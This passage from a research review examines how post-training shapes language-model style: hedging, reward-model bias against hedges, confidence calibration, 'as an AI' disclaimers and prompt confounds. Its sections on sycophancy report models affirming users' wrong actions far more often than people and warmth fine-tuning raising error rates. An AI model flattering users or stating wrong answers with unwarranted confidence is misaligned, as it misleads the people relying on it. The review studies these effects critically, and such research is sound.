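| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

In a related test on mathematics problems, the OpenAssistant model picked the correct answer only about half the time even without hedges. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss is not evidence of better judgement.

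The last column shows the effect of a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each text into a list of numbers, the vector h, and computes the reward from it. Fein and colleagues averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct answers and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then replaced h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes whatever part of h lies along that direction. Afterwards a hedge cost at most 1.8 points of accuracy, and in two models it slightly helped. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

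Before the correction, the reward models penalised hedges almost regardless of whether they could identify the right answer. Skywork's Llama model preferred the direct version of a correct MMLU answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't. After the correction, these figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model favoured directness mainly on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly. This is closer to how one would want an assistant to hedge.

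Fein and colleagues did not train language models with either version of the reward models, so their results don't show how much the bias reduces hedging in practice. Ulmer and colleagues cite one study that found a bias towards high-certainty answers both in a reward model and in a model trained with DPO. A reward model's penalty on hedges may carry over only partly to the language model trained with it, as the bias towards bold type did in the earlier formatting experiment.

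### Hedging in scientific abstracts

In the PubMed continuations that Juzek and colleagues collected, instruct models don't use generally fewer hedges than base models. This suggests that preference training doesn't suppress hedges everywhere, since that would reduce them in ordinary prose too. The table gives Lexical Alignment Scores, which are positive for words that models use more than people do.

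| Word | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| "suggest" | 0.096 | 0.093 |
| "may" | 0.030 | not among the 20 highest scores |
| "could" | not among the 20 highest scores | 0.061 |

Base models already overuse "suggest". The share of 50-word windows containing the word is 9.6 percentage points higher in their text than in human text, and later training hardly changes the gap. If assistants seem to write "these findings suggest" too often, preference training is probably not the main cause.

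It is unclear whether the use of "may" fell. The word is absent from the instruct models' list, but the lowest score on that list is 0.059, so "may" would be absent even if its score had stayed at 0.030.

The evidence for a rise is strongest for "could", which scores 0.053 on the Triangulated Preference Shift. That score can't exceed the increase from base to instruct models, so the instruct models must have used "could" in at least 5.3 percentage points more of the windows on average. Given the 0.061 in the table, the base models used it in at most 0.8 points more of the windows than people did. Almost all of the overuse therefore appeared after the base stage, whether in SFT or in preference training.

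The results for "suggest" and "could" conflict with the claim that later training removes hedges in general, but not with the penalties in reward models. Fein and colleagues used questions with one right answer, where a hedge makes the reply less useful to a reader who only wants the answer. In an abstract, "suggest" conventionally introduces a conclusion, and leaving it out would look careless to a scientist. Raters could easily penalise hedges in trivia answers and accept them in abstracts. "Could" may also have become more common because instruct models write more about possible applications, as in "this could improve treatment", without hedging the findings any more.

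### Doubt about facts and other kinds of caution

Users' complaints and the research on rewards conflict less once we separate the different things people call hedging. The table applies a word list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* to four invented sentences. The paper deliberately limits the list to expressions of doubt about a claim.

| Kind of caution | Invented example | Matches in the word list |
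|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a fact | "The bridge probably opened in 1932." | "probably" |
| Disclaimer | "I'm not a doctor, so ask one before you change the dose." | none |
| Polite softening | "You might want to shorten the second paragraph." | "might" |
| Balanced framing | "Some economists support the tariff, while others oppose it." | none |

Readers could see factual hedges, disclaimers, balanced sentences and polite suggestions all as hedging, but only factual hedges express doubt about a fact. A researcher who counts hedging words from a list can include polite suggestions but miss disclaimers and balanced sentences. If a model lost most of its factual hedges and gained many disclaimers, the researcher could correctly report a fall in hedging by that measure even though the model seemed more evasive to users.

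Preference training can be expected to affect different kinds of hedging differently. A company may want raters to reward disclaimers because they can protect it from blame for bad advice, and balanced answers because they can avoid offending readers on either side of a dispute. Neither motive applies to "probably" before a date. Disclaimers probably become more common during later training, since they were part of the wording that set chat models apart in the 2023 token-by-token comparison.

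Polite softening depends on the social situation. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status or discuss serious consequences. They put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied the relationship between the model and its questioner. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or in numbers, or left it out. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. The questions were identical, so the models' knowledge can't explain the difference.

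Even hedges about facts differ in strength. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an assistant's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on the answer 4% of the time when the reply began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% when it began "I believe it's", and 68% when it began "It is likely it's". A shift from "I'm not sure" to "it is likely" would make answers sound much more confident without changing the number of hedges.

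In the same experiment, participants relied on plain statements 86% of the time, nearly as often as on statements with boosters (89%). If training replaces hedges with plain statements, as we would expect from the raters' preferences, readers will take the answers as confident even though the rate of boosters hasn't changed.

This distinction can reconcile the complaints, the penalties and the abstracts. On this account, preference training reduces expressed doubt in short factual answers, leaves conventional scientific hedges largely alone, and adds disclaimers or balanced framing where a developer wants them. The account is plausible, but the evidence for its parts comes from different models and tasks. A direct test would count all four kinds of caution in the same model before and after preference training.

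### Whether hedges track confidence

A fall in hedging is appropriate if the model has become more reliable, and harmful if it has not. Zhou and colleagues found that answers with hedges were right less often than answers with boosters (32% against 53%, where guessing would score 25%). But 53% is low for answers that express certainty. In Ulmer and colleagues' experiment, how well hedges and boosters matched accuracy varied with the model and the social setting. At one extreme, hedges appeared only on wrong answers and boosters only on right ones, and at the other the pattern was reversed.

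Both tests compare wording with correctness, but a model could be wrong and still report its own confidence faithfully, or use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests for this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain.

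A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated as the share of its further answers to the same question that didn't contradict the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. Averaging this over all the sentences with a given marker gave the confidence that the marker usually signals in that model and dataset. Sentences without a hedge were a separate category.

Within a dataset, these averages were fairly stable. A marker's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences containing that marker with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the average came from a different dataset, the error rose in every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. A reader who learned how much confidence "probably" signals in a model's answers about history could therefore misjudge the word in its answers about medicine.

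Different markers also signalled similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked them in roughly the same order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the unhedged sentences. When those sentences were excluded, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for one small Qwen model. A reader therefore learns more from whether a model hedges than from whether it writes "possibly" or "probably".

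These were finished assistants, so the results don't show whether preference training made their hedges more or less faithful. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured confidence at separate training stages, though by probability instead of wording. They put 22,267 trivia questions to four checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, starting with its Llama base model. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

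| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confidence rose at every training stage, and confident answers became less reliable. DPO increased the rate of confident errors by 1.63 percentage points, more than either SFT or RLVR alone but less than the two combined. The exact figures may be unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists 38 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 base model and another lists 63, for what appears to be the same test.

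The answers in this test averaged about three tokens, too short to include hedges, but the results suggest another reason models might hedge less. If training makes a model assign higher probabilities to its answers, and its wording accurately reflects those probabilities, it would hedge less after each stage even if hedges had no effect on scores from raters or reward models. A drop in the use of "perhaps" between the SFT and DPO checkpoints would then partly reflect greater confidence, whether or not the model had become more accurate.

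Faithful hedging would also fail to warn readers about many of these errors. When Huang and colleagues resampled the finished models' confident wrong answers at temperature 0.7, 68.4% of them repeated the same false name. By Liu and Cohan's measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is fully confident in it, so a model whose hedges perfectly matched its confidence would state that answer without hedging.

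## Relational wording and first-person phrasing

Users who complain about relational wording often mention praise for ordinary questions, stock reassurance and repeated offers of help. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such complaints and the related research for models from eight developers, up to 1 October 2026. It found persistent complaints and some reports of clearer prose, but few comparable measurements of the newest models. Most published studies tested earlier generations.

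The review separates praise and stock empathy from sycophancy, which is agreement or approval that the facts don't justify. A model can compliment a question and then correct the mistake in it, or endorse a terrible plan without any praise or empathy. A word list can find phrases like "great question" or "that sounds hard", but to detect sycophancy, a researcher has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation called for.

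### Approval of users' actions

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, approved of users' actions. Another language model judged whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the share of affirming answers among those that took a clear position.

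The best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is probably a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. For 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the human rate is zero by construction and the models averaged 51%, so a ratio can't be calculated. For 3,027 general requests for advice, the paper reports that the models were 48% above a human rate of 39%. Its graph labels each model with the difference from that 39%, which suggests percentage points and an endorsement rate of about 87%. If the 48% is a ratio instead, the rate was about 58%. Models approved more often than people on either reading, but the gap is 48 points on the first and about 19 on the second.

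These figures don't measure wording. "You did what's right for you" counts as an endorsement, though a list of complimentary words would probably miss it. The study tested only finished assistants, so it can't show which stage of training made them so approving.

One of the paper's three experiments separates approval from style. The researchers asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute in which most Reddit users had blamed the person in their position. Each participant then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Participants rated the approving replies higher in quality. Style had no significant effect on those ratings or on how far participants felt they were in the right.

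If raters react as people in the dispute experiment did, preference training would reward approval directly and warm wording only when it accompanies approval. Wu and colleagues say the two often occur together. They also summarise an earlier study by Sharma and others, in which answers that matched the user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings. But the participants in the dispute experiment each read one reply about their own supposed behaviour, whereas raters usually compare two answers to someone else's question. The experiment could also have missed a small effect of style.

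### Fine-tuning for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) deliberately trained models to use warmer wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from people's conversations with ChatGPT, using more empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validation while keeping each answer's meaning. They then used SFT to train five instruct models on the rewritten answers: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The models' warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off.

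The warmer models also made more mistakes. The table shows how much their error rates rose on four tests.

| Test | Rise in error rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rate was 7.43 points higher than the originals' on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness. When users included a wrong belief with the question, the gap was 11 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average and presumably describes the harder conditions.

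To check whether any fine-tuning would raise error rates, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, emotionally neutral style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points. The extra errors therefore probably came from the warmth, although the two sets of rewritten answers may have differed in other ways.

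The result makes it harder to treat relational wording as pure style. The researchers told GPT-4o to change only the phrasing and checked 50 of its rewrites, yet the models trained on them gave different answers to factual questions. A model that learns to sound supportive may also learn to behave as supportive people tend to in the training text, which includes avoiding contradicting others.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the same training procedure made models warmer or colder depending on the examples, which fits the view that there is no single effect. Their experiment doesn't show what ordinary RLHF did, because they used SFT, chose warm examples deliberately and started from models that had already been through their developers' later training.

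### Kindness and honesty during preference training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tracked models during preference training. The models read short stories in which, for example, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The story gives the expert's real opinion as a rating from one to five stars. The model then picks the expert's reply from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

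The researchers analysed these choices with a model of polite speech from cognitive science. In it, a speaker with the real opinion s chooses the reply u with a probability proportional to

exp(α · [ω₁ · U_inf(u, s) + ω₂ · U_soc(u) + ω₃ · U_pre(u)])

U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the real opinion. U_soc is the number of stars the listener would expect after hearing the reply, so it is higher for kinder replies. U_pre measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The three ω values weight these goals, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

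In an invented example, a cake deserves one star and the speaker is choosing between "terrible" and "not amazing". After "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", those figures are 0.25 and 2.4. With α set to 4 and U_pre ignored, a speaker who puts a weight of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness favours "terrible" by about 6 to 1. If the weights are swapped, the speaker favours "not amazing" by about 7 to 1. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights from many such choices at evenly spaced checkpoints.

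Eight training runs combined two starting models (from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families), two preference datasets and two methods, DPO and PPO. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. If wording shifts as early, even a short preference stage could change it noticeably.

The starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method. With every combination of data and method, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did and less on projecting a particular balance between kindness and informativeness. Training on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements that emphasises harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness than training on the synthetic UltraFeedback dataset, but neither dataset made the two models converge. The method mainly affected the projected balance, measured from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). PPO brought this to about 0.7 in all four runs,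 while DPO brought it almost to 1 for Qwen.

Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference to the "base model" and its pretraining data, but both starting models were instruct models. The difference could just as well come from the SFT and preference training that Alibaba and Meta had already given them, so the study provides little evidence that politeness comes from pretraining. The comparison of methods is also weakened because the reward model used in PPO was trained on parts of both preference datasets.

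The task is also not a close test of relational wording. The model chooses how much of a harsh opinion to reveal by giving the letter of a multiple-choice option, so it can't add "I love that you baked this yourself!" The results are better evidence about tact than about warmth.

### Emotion in summaries

One study seems to contradict the idea that training makes models warmer. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B summarise Reddit posts and news articles after SFT, and again after further training with PPO or DPO. They report that the summaries lost emotional content after this preference training. For instance, the SFT model might call a situation "deeply concerning", while the later model might state the facts neutrally.

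The researchers scored the sentiment of each summary with an automatic classifier and calculated the variance of these scores. The last column below is worked out from their results.

| Training | β | Variance of sentiment | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
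| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

The comparison is the right one for isolating preference training, but the results are hard to trust. The falls reported in the text, 30–40% for PPO and 25–30% for DPO, don't match the range in the table. The effect of β is even stranger. β penalizes movement away from the SFT model, so raising it should eventually bring the variance back towards 0.210, but here every increase takes the variance further away.

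Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the loss of emotion to the KL penalty, and *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) proposes the same cause. But on its own that penalty would preserve the tone of the SFT model, whose summaries were more emotional. A reward model that scores neutral summaries higher would be a more natural explanation, though it wouldn't account for the effect of β.

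Lower variance doesn't necessarily mean neutrality, because the scores would also move closer together if a model gave sad posts cheerful summaries. Human judgements provide some evidence of neutrality. Three annotators looked at 50 pairs of summaries and found the RLHF versions more neutral, with an average score of 2.1 compared with 3.4 for the SFT versions.

Even if the finding holds up, it is compatible with warmer assistants. A summary conveys the original author's feelings, while relational wording addresses the reader. A rater might want a neutral account of a Reddit post and still appreciate sympathy in a reply to a personal problem. Preference training could therefore make the same model's summaries less emotional and its conversational replies warmer.

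No one seems to have published a count of praise, empathy or offers of help in the same model before and after preference training. Without such a count, it is unclear whether ordinary RLHF made assistants warmer or whether the warmth came from the example answers they were trained on.

### Four uses of "I"

First-person phrasing is hard to measure by counting because assistants use "I" for different purposes. The examples and rates (per 1,000 words) in this table are invented.

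| Use | Example | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | "I think the second draft is clearer." | 5 | 2 |
| Service | "I can help you plan the trip." | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | 1 | 1.5 |
| Self-description | "As an AI, I don't have a body." | 1 | 1.5 |
| All uses | | 9 | 9 |

This model gives opinions less than half as often as before, offers help twice as often, and refuses and describes itself more. These changes offset each other, so a count of every "I" would show no change. There are good reasons to expect such opposite shifts. Raters who dislike hedges may penalise "I think", while a developer's safety rules may call for more refusals, and neither pressure has much to do with offers of help.

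Classifying first-person phrasing takes more than a search for "I". "As an AI, I can't give medical advice" is both a refusal and a self-description, and "Happy to help!" offers a service without the pronoun. In a base model's output, "I" often refers to a human narrator in the text the model is imitating. Later training could replace many of these narrators with an assistant that uses "I" just as often, so a count of the pronoun could miss the change.

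Few published studies count any of these uses across training stages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* includes the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B, and Biber's list of features includes first-person pronouns, but a single rate for the pronoun would combine all four uses.

### Where "as an AI" comes from

The best evidence on where this phrasing comes from is about how models describe themselves. Šekrst searched training data for the phrase "as an AI language model". It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, but it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma and 2,664 times per billion in a dataset of example answers.

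The rates differ enormously, but the absolute counts may be similar. If these rates held for OLMo 2, its 4 trillion pretraining tokens would contain the phrase about 1,100 times and its 0.6 billion SFT tokens about 1,600 times. Šekrst also distinguishes pretraining text, which depicts machines that talk, from the example answers, in which the machine is the speaker.

This supports the view that self-description comes from SFT. The effect of later preference training on the phrase's frequency depends mainly on whether the phrase is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

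Prompt formatting also affects how models describe themselves. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight open instruct models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that they used more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", and less wording such as "I feel", with the chat template than without it. Part of a difference in disclaimers between a base model and its instruct version could therefore come from the template. Maczan also made the disclaimers more or less common by adding or removing a single direction in the models' internal activity, much as Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from reward models.

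### HumT and DumT

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human-like a text sounds without using a word list. Their score, HumT, relies on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For a text s, cut to its first 300 characters, it is

HumT(s) = ln( [P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)] / P("It said" + s) )

where P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the words in brackets. "Hello!" scores above zero because people are much likelier than things to say it, and a piece of computer code scores below zero. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth score works in the same way, with speakers such as "the friend" and "the mentor" set against "the stranger" and "the examiner".

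HumT combines relational wording and first-person phrasing in one score. The researchers found more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language in the highest-scoring texts than in the lowest-scoring ones. The score therefore can't show whether a drop came from fewer compliments or fewer opinions.

Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers scored slightly lower for human-likeness, on average, in all five collections of preference judgements they tested, although many developers assume that users like human-like answers. Three of the collections are common in RLHF research, and two come from people using chatbots. The gap was largest in PRISM, where the mean score was 0.04 for preferred answers and 0.08 for the others. Since the score is a logarithm, the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. In the other four collections, the difference was 1% or 2%. Among replies to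 greetings in PRISM, preferred answers were 3% more human-like, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

These gaps may partly reflect differences in model quality. In several of the pairs printed in the paper, an early open model such as Falcon wrote the human-like answer, while GPT-4 or Claude wrote the preferred one. People may have chosen the preferred answers for their quality rather than their more impersonal tone. Whatever the reason, a reward model trained on these preferences could learn to favour that tone.

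The researchers also compared models' answers with ordinary web text. The answers sounded more human-like, so they infer that the tone comes from later training rather than pretraining. Context shift, Mahapatra's proposed explanation for headers and lists, applies here too, because conversational replies would probably sound more human-like than an average web page even if a base model wrote them.

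Cheng and colleagues used DPO to reduce human-like tone, in a method they call DumT. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 pairs selected so that the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score, and trained a control copy on 500 randomly chosen pairs. On 3,565 test prompts, the DumT copy had lower HumT scores than both the original model and the control.

The control also scored lower than the original, although nobody had selected its training pairs for tone. This is direct evidence that ordinary preference data can make a model sound less human-like, contrary to the assumption that such training generally adds warmth. But it comes from one small run on a model that Meta had already finished training, so it can't show how Meta's own preference training affected the tone.

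The researchers collected judgements on 500 prompts for which the DumT answer was clearly less human-like. A majority of annotators preferred the DumT answer for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some annotators liked the original answers for being friendly and engaging, while others found them too friendly or objected to apologies from a system that can't feel sorry.

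In the paper's examples, offers of help and praise disappear while self-description stays or grows, which suggests that different uses of "I" could change in different directions. One rejected answer in the training data begins "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred answer goes straight to the instructions. In another pair, the rejected answer to a question about age is "i am 30 years old", and the preferred one explains that the writer is an AI without a physical form. After training, one of the model's answers lost the opening "A great choice!", and another gained the phrase "As a neutral AI". These are only examples, and the researchers did not count how often each use occurs.

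Whether "I" helps an answer may also depend on the task. In the first version of RewardBench, the preferred answers in ordinary chat sound more human-like than the rejected ones, and may open with "Sure, I can help with that!". In one of its mathematics tests, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. A reward model trained on similar data could learn to score answers containing the word higher in conversation and lower in mathematics.

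### The ratchet-effect hypothesis

*The Ratchet Effect* (Warzecha, 2026) proposes that RLHF teaches models to disown experiences because raters mark down answers in which a model describes experiences of its own. It also predicts that a prompt urging the model to deny having experiences should change its wording a lot, because it works in the same direction as the training, while a prompt permitting it to talk about experiences should change its wording less, because it works against the training.

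The evidence so far is a pilot study with three open models. Warzecha decided in advance that a ratio of at least 2.0 between the two effects would count as confirmation. The ratio was 2.96 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.89 for Mistral 7B. The third model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to remove restrictions, did not show this pattern and followed the prompts.

Setting the threshold in advance strengthens the study, but two models are a very small sample. The control's later training differed as a whole, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Mahapatra treats the Mistral 7B instruct model in his study as not having gone through RLHF. If that is also true of the version Warzecha tested, the asymmetry can arise without human ratings, which is another problem for the theory.

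SFT could produce the same pattern, since a model trained on thousands of example answers containing "as an AI language model" would also deny experiences more readily than it described them. Running Warzecha's prompts on the public SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, with the same chat template, would help distinguish the explanations. If RLHF-style training is the cause, the asymmetry should be weak after SFT and grow at the preference stage. Šekrst's counts give some reason to expect that much of it would already be present after SFT.

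## Separating training from prompts and sampling

A base model normally continues plain text, while its instruct version answers a request in a chat template, so the usual comparison changes both the training and the prompt. If the instruct model hedges more, the cause may be its training, the prompt, or both, because an answer to a question tends to be worded differently from the continuation of an article.

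The hedge rates in this table are invented and are given per 1,000 words. A base model can continue a conversation if the prompt is a plain-text dialogue that ends where the assistant's reply begins.

| Model | Plain text to continue | Written dialogue (base) or chat template (instruct) | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.0 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Instruct | 5.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| Effect of training | +1.0 | +0.5 | |

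The usual comparison is between 4.0 and 7.0, a rise of 3.0. But training raises the rate by only 1.0 when both models continue plain text, and by only 0.5 when both take part in a conversation. The prompt accounts for the other 2.0 or 2.5. Both figures for training are correct because its effect depends on the prompt in this example. A study with only the two usual measurements can't separate the effects of training and the prompt, since the rise could also be 3.0 if the prompt had no effect.

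### Comparisons with the same prompt

Three of the four measurements come from Maczan's study of how models describe themselves. The study collected ten answers from each model in eight base–instruct pairs to each of ten prompts that invite self-description. Another language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer, or wording such as "I feel" that claims an inner life.

| Wording | Base, plain text | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, chat template |
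|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| "I feel" and similar | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Disclaimers rise by 41 percentage points in the usual comparison, and by 24 points when both models receive plain text. Wording such as "I feel" falls by 4.5 points in the usual comparison, but on plain text the instruct models used it 9.5 points more often than the base models. Depending on the format, a researcher could report that later training suppresses claims of feeling or that it encourages them.

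Some of that rise may not be self-description, because without the template nothing marks the reply as the assistant's own. When Gemma 2 9B was asked without the template what it feels like to be itself, it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", which could be the start of a poem.

The missing measurement, a base model's output with the chat template, can be hard to obtain. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when the prompt contained the template's special markers. The researchers gave it plain text instead and acknowledge that their comparison therefore mixes the effects of training and template. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the instruct model's answers to introspective questions and in fewer than 9% of the base model's, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the gap is due to training.

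All four measurements are easier to get when the model doesn't have to write freely. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested base and instruct models in both formats, but each model only had to complete a decision. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also reports results in both formats for every checkpoint. It measures firmness as a lead in logits, the raw scores that determine a model's token probabilities. A base model with 70 billion parameters scored 3.5 on plain text and 2.1 in the chat template, while an instruct model with 8 billion scored 5.0 and 5.9.

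The template lowered the base model's score and raised the instruct model's. The gap between them was 1.5 on plain text and 3.8 in chat. The usual comparison would give 2.4, so that comparison can also understate a difference. The two models differ in size as well as training, but the researchers found that size adds little firmness to a base model. They conclude that the instruct models' extra firmness comes from their weights and not from the template. Testing both models in both formats can therefore support a training explanation as well as undermine one.

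Giving base and instruct models the same prompt may also put the instruct models at a disadvantage. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave both kinds of model the same text to complete, then tested 21 instruct models again in their own formats to address this. A similar concern applies to wording, since people rarely ask an assistant to continue half an article, and an instruct model's habits in that task may be a poor guide to its ordinary answers.

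A written dialogue has the opposite problem, because its wording can supply the style under study. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that later training matters most for the earlier tokens of an answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) proposes that a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", may be enough to give a base model the narrow range of continuations typical of an assistant. A script that begins the assistant's reply with "Sure" may therefore make the base model sound like an assistant for the rest of the reply. Studies of instruct models also use such openings. Nieth and colleagues began the models' replies in their creative-writing task with "Certainly, here is my answer:". These openings are part of the prompt, and every model in a comparison should receive the same one.

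In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) used a more neutral method to keep base models on task. They gave every model a story idea and the first 20 tokens of a human story, so that even a base model would usually continue with fiction. Across five pairs of base and instruct models, the instruct models' stories were less varied even without a chat template, and adding the template typically reduced variety further. A study that compared base models only with templated instruct models would have attributed both reductions to training.

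*The Price of Format* (2025) also attributes a loss of variety to chat templates. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models were asked for a metaphor about time. With the chat template, they mostly called it a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also called it a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Someone who counted "river" as a sign of AI style would therefore find much less of it after removing the template, even though the models hadn't changed.

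### How far prompts alone can change style

The wording of a request can matter as much as its format. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives. Each model received each story with three requests: to improve it, simply to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen measured how much 13 markers changed between the originals and the rewrites using Cohen's d, which divides the change in a marker by a standard deviation.

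The average size of the change was 1.11 when the model was told to "improve" the story and 1.16 for "rewrite". Adding an instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced it to 0.76, 32% less than for "improve" alone, but 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction as they did under "improve".

First-person pronouns fell by 8.6% under that plain request, and asking the models to preserve the author's voice weakened this effect by only about 10–15%. Contractions fell by 31% under the plain request but rose slightly in GPT-5.4's and Claude's rewrites when the models were asked to preserve the voice. The pronouns here refer to the person telling the story, so their decline doesn't measure how often models refer to themselves.

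All three requests moved most markers the same way, so the models probably share a tendency towards polished prose that doesn't depend on the wording of any one request. Without their base models, we can't tell which stage of training that tendency comes from. The size of the shift also varied with the source text. Contractions fell about twice as much in transcribed oral histories (d = −1.15) as in Reddit posts (d = −0.53), perhaps because the transcribed speech contained more of them to begin with.

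Assigning a model a role in the prompt can change the kinds of words it uses. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (*Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the medical model MedGemma 5,000 questions from people caring for relatives with dementia. They asked each model to inform, coach, relate to or listen to the caregiver, and counted words with LIWC, a standard dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. The "relate" and "listen" roles increased pronoun use, especially in Llama and MedGemma. "Inform" tended to increase words about thinking, and "coach" generally reduced emotional words.

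All four roles made answers shorter, but the main effects remained after the researchers controlled for length. Comparisons with the default condition are harder to interpret than comparisons between roles, because the default condition had neither a role nor the background passages about dementia. Even so, the results show that one set of weights can produce quite different amounts of relational wording. If a developer changes a product's hidden system prompt when it releases a new model, users may mistake the effect of that prompt for an effect of training.

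### Changes during a conversation

A prompt's effect can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be helpful but cold, without empathy or human-like expressions. Each model answered 100 messages from each of 100 scripted users. Another language model scored the replies on seven-point scales.

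Over the first 33 turns, the instruction lowered the score for empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points compared with the same model's default. Over the full 100 turns, the cold assistants' empathy scores rose by 0.48 to 0.82 points and their human-likeness scores by 0.32 to 0.82, but they were still much colder than the default assistants. The human-likeness figures are less reliable, because the judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's (r = 0.54).

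Reani and colleagues interpret the drift as a return to a style that the developers' training favours. The experiment included no base models, so this remains a guess, and the users' messages could also explain the drift. It was about twice as large in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. People discussing illness or distress probably write more emotionally, and a model that picks up its user's style would become warmer for that reason alone.

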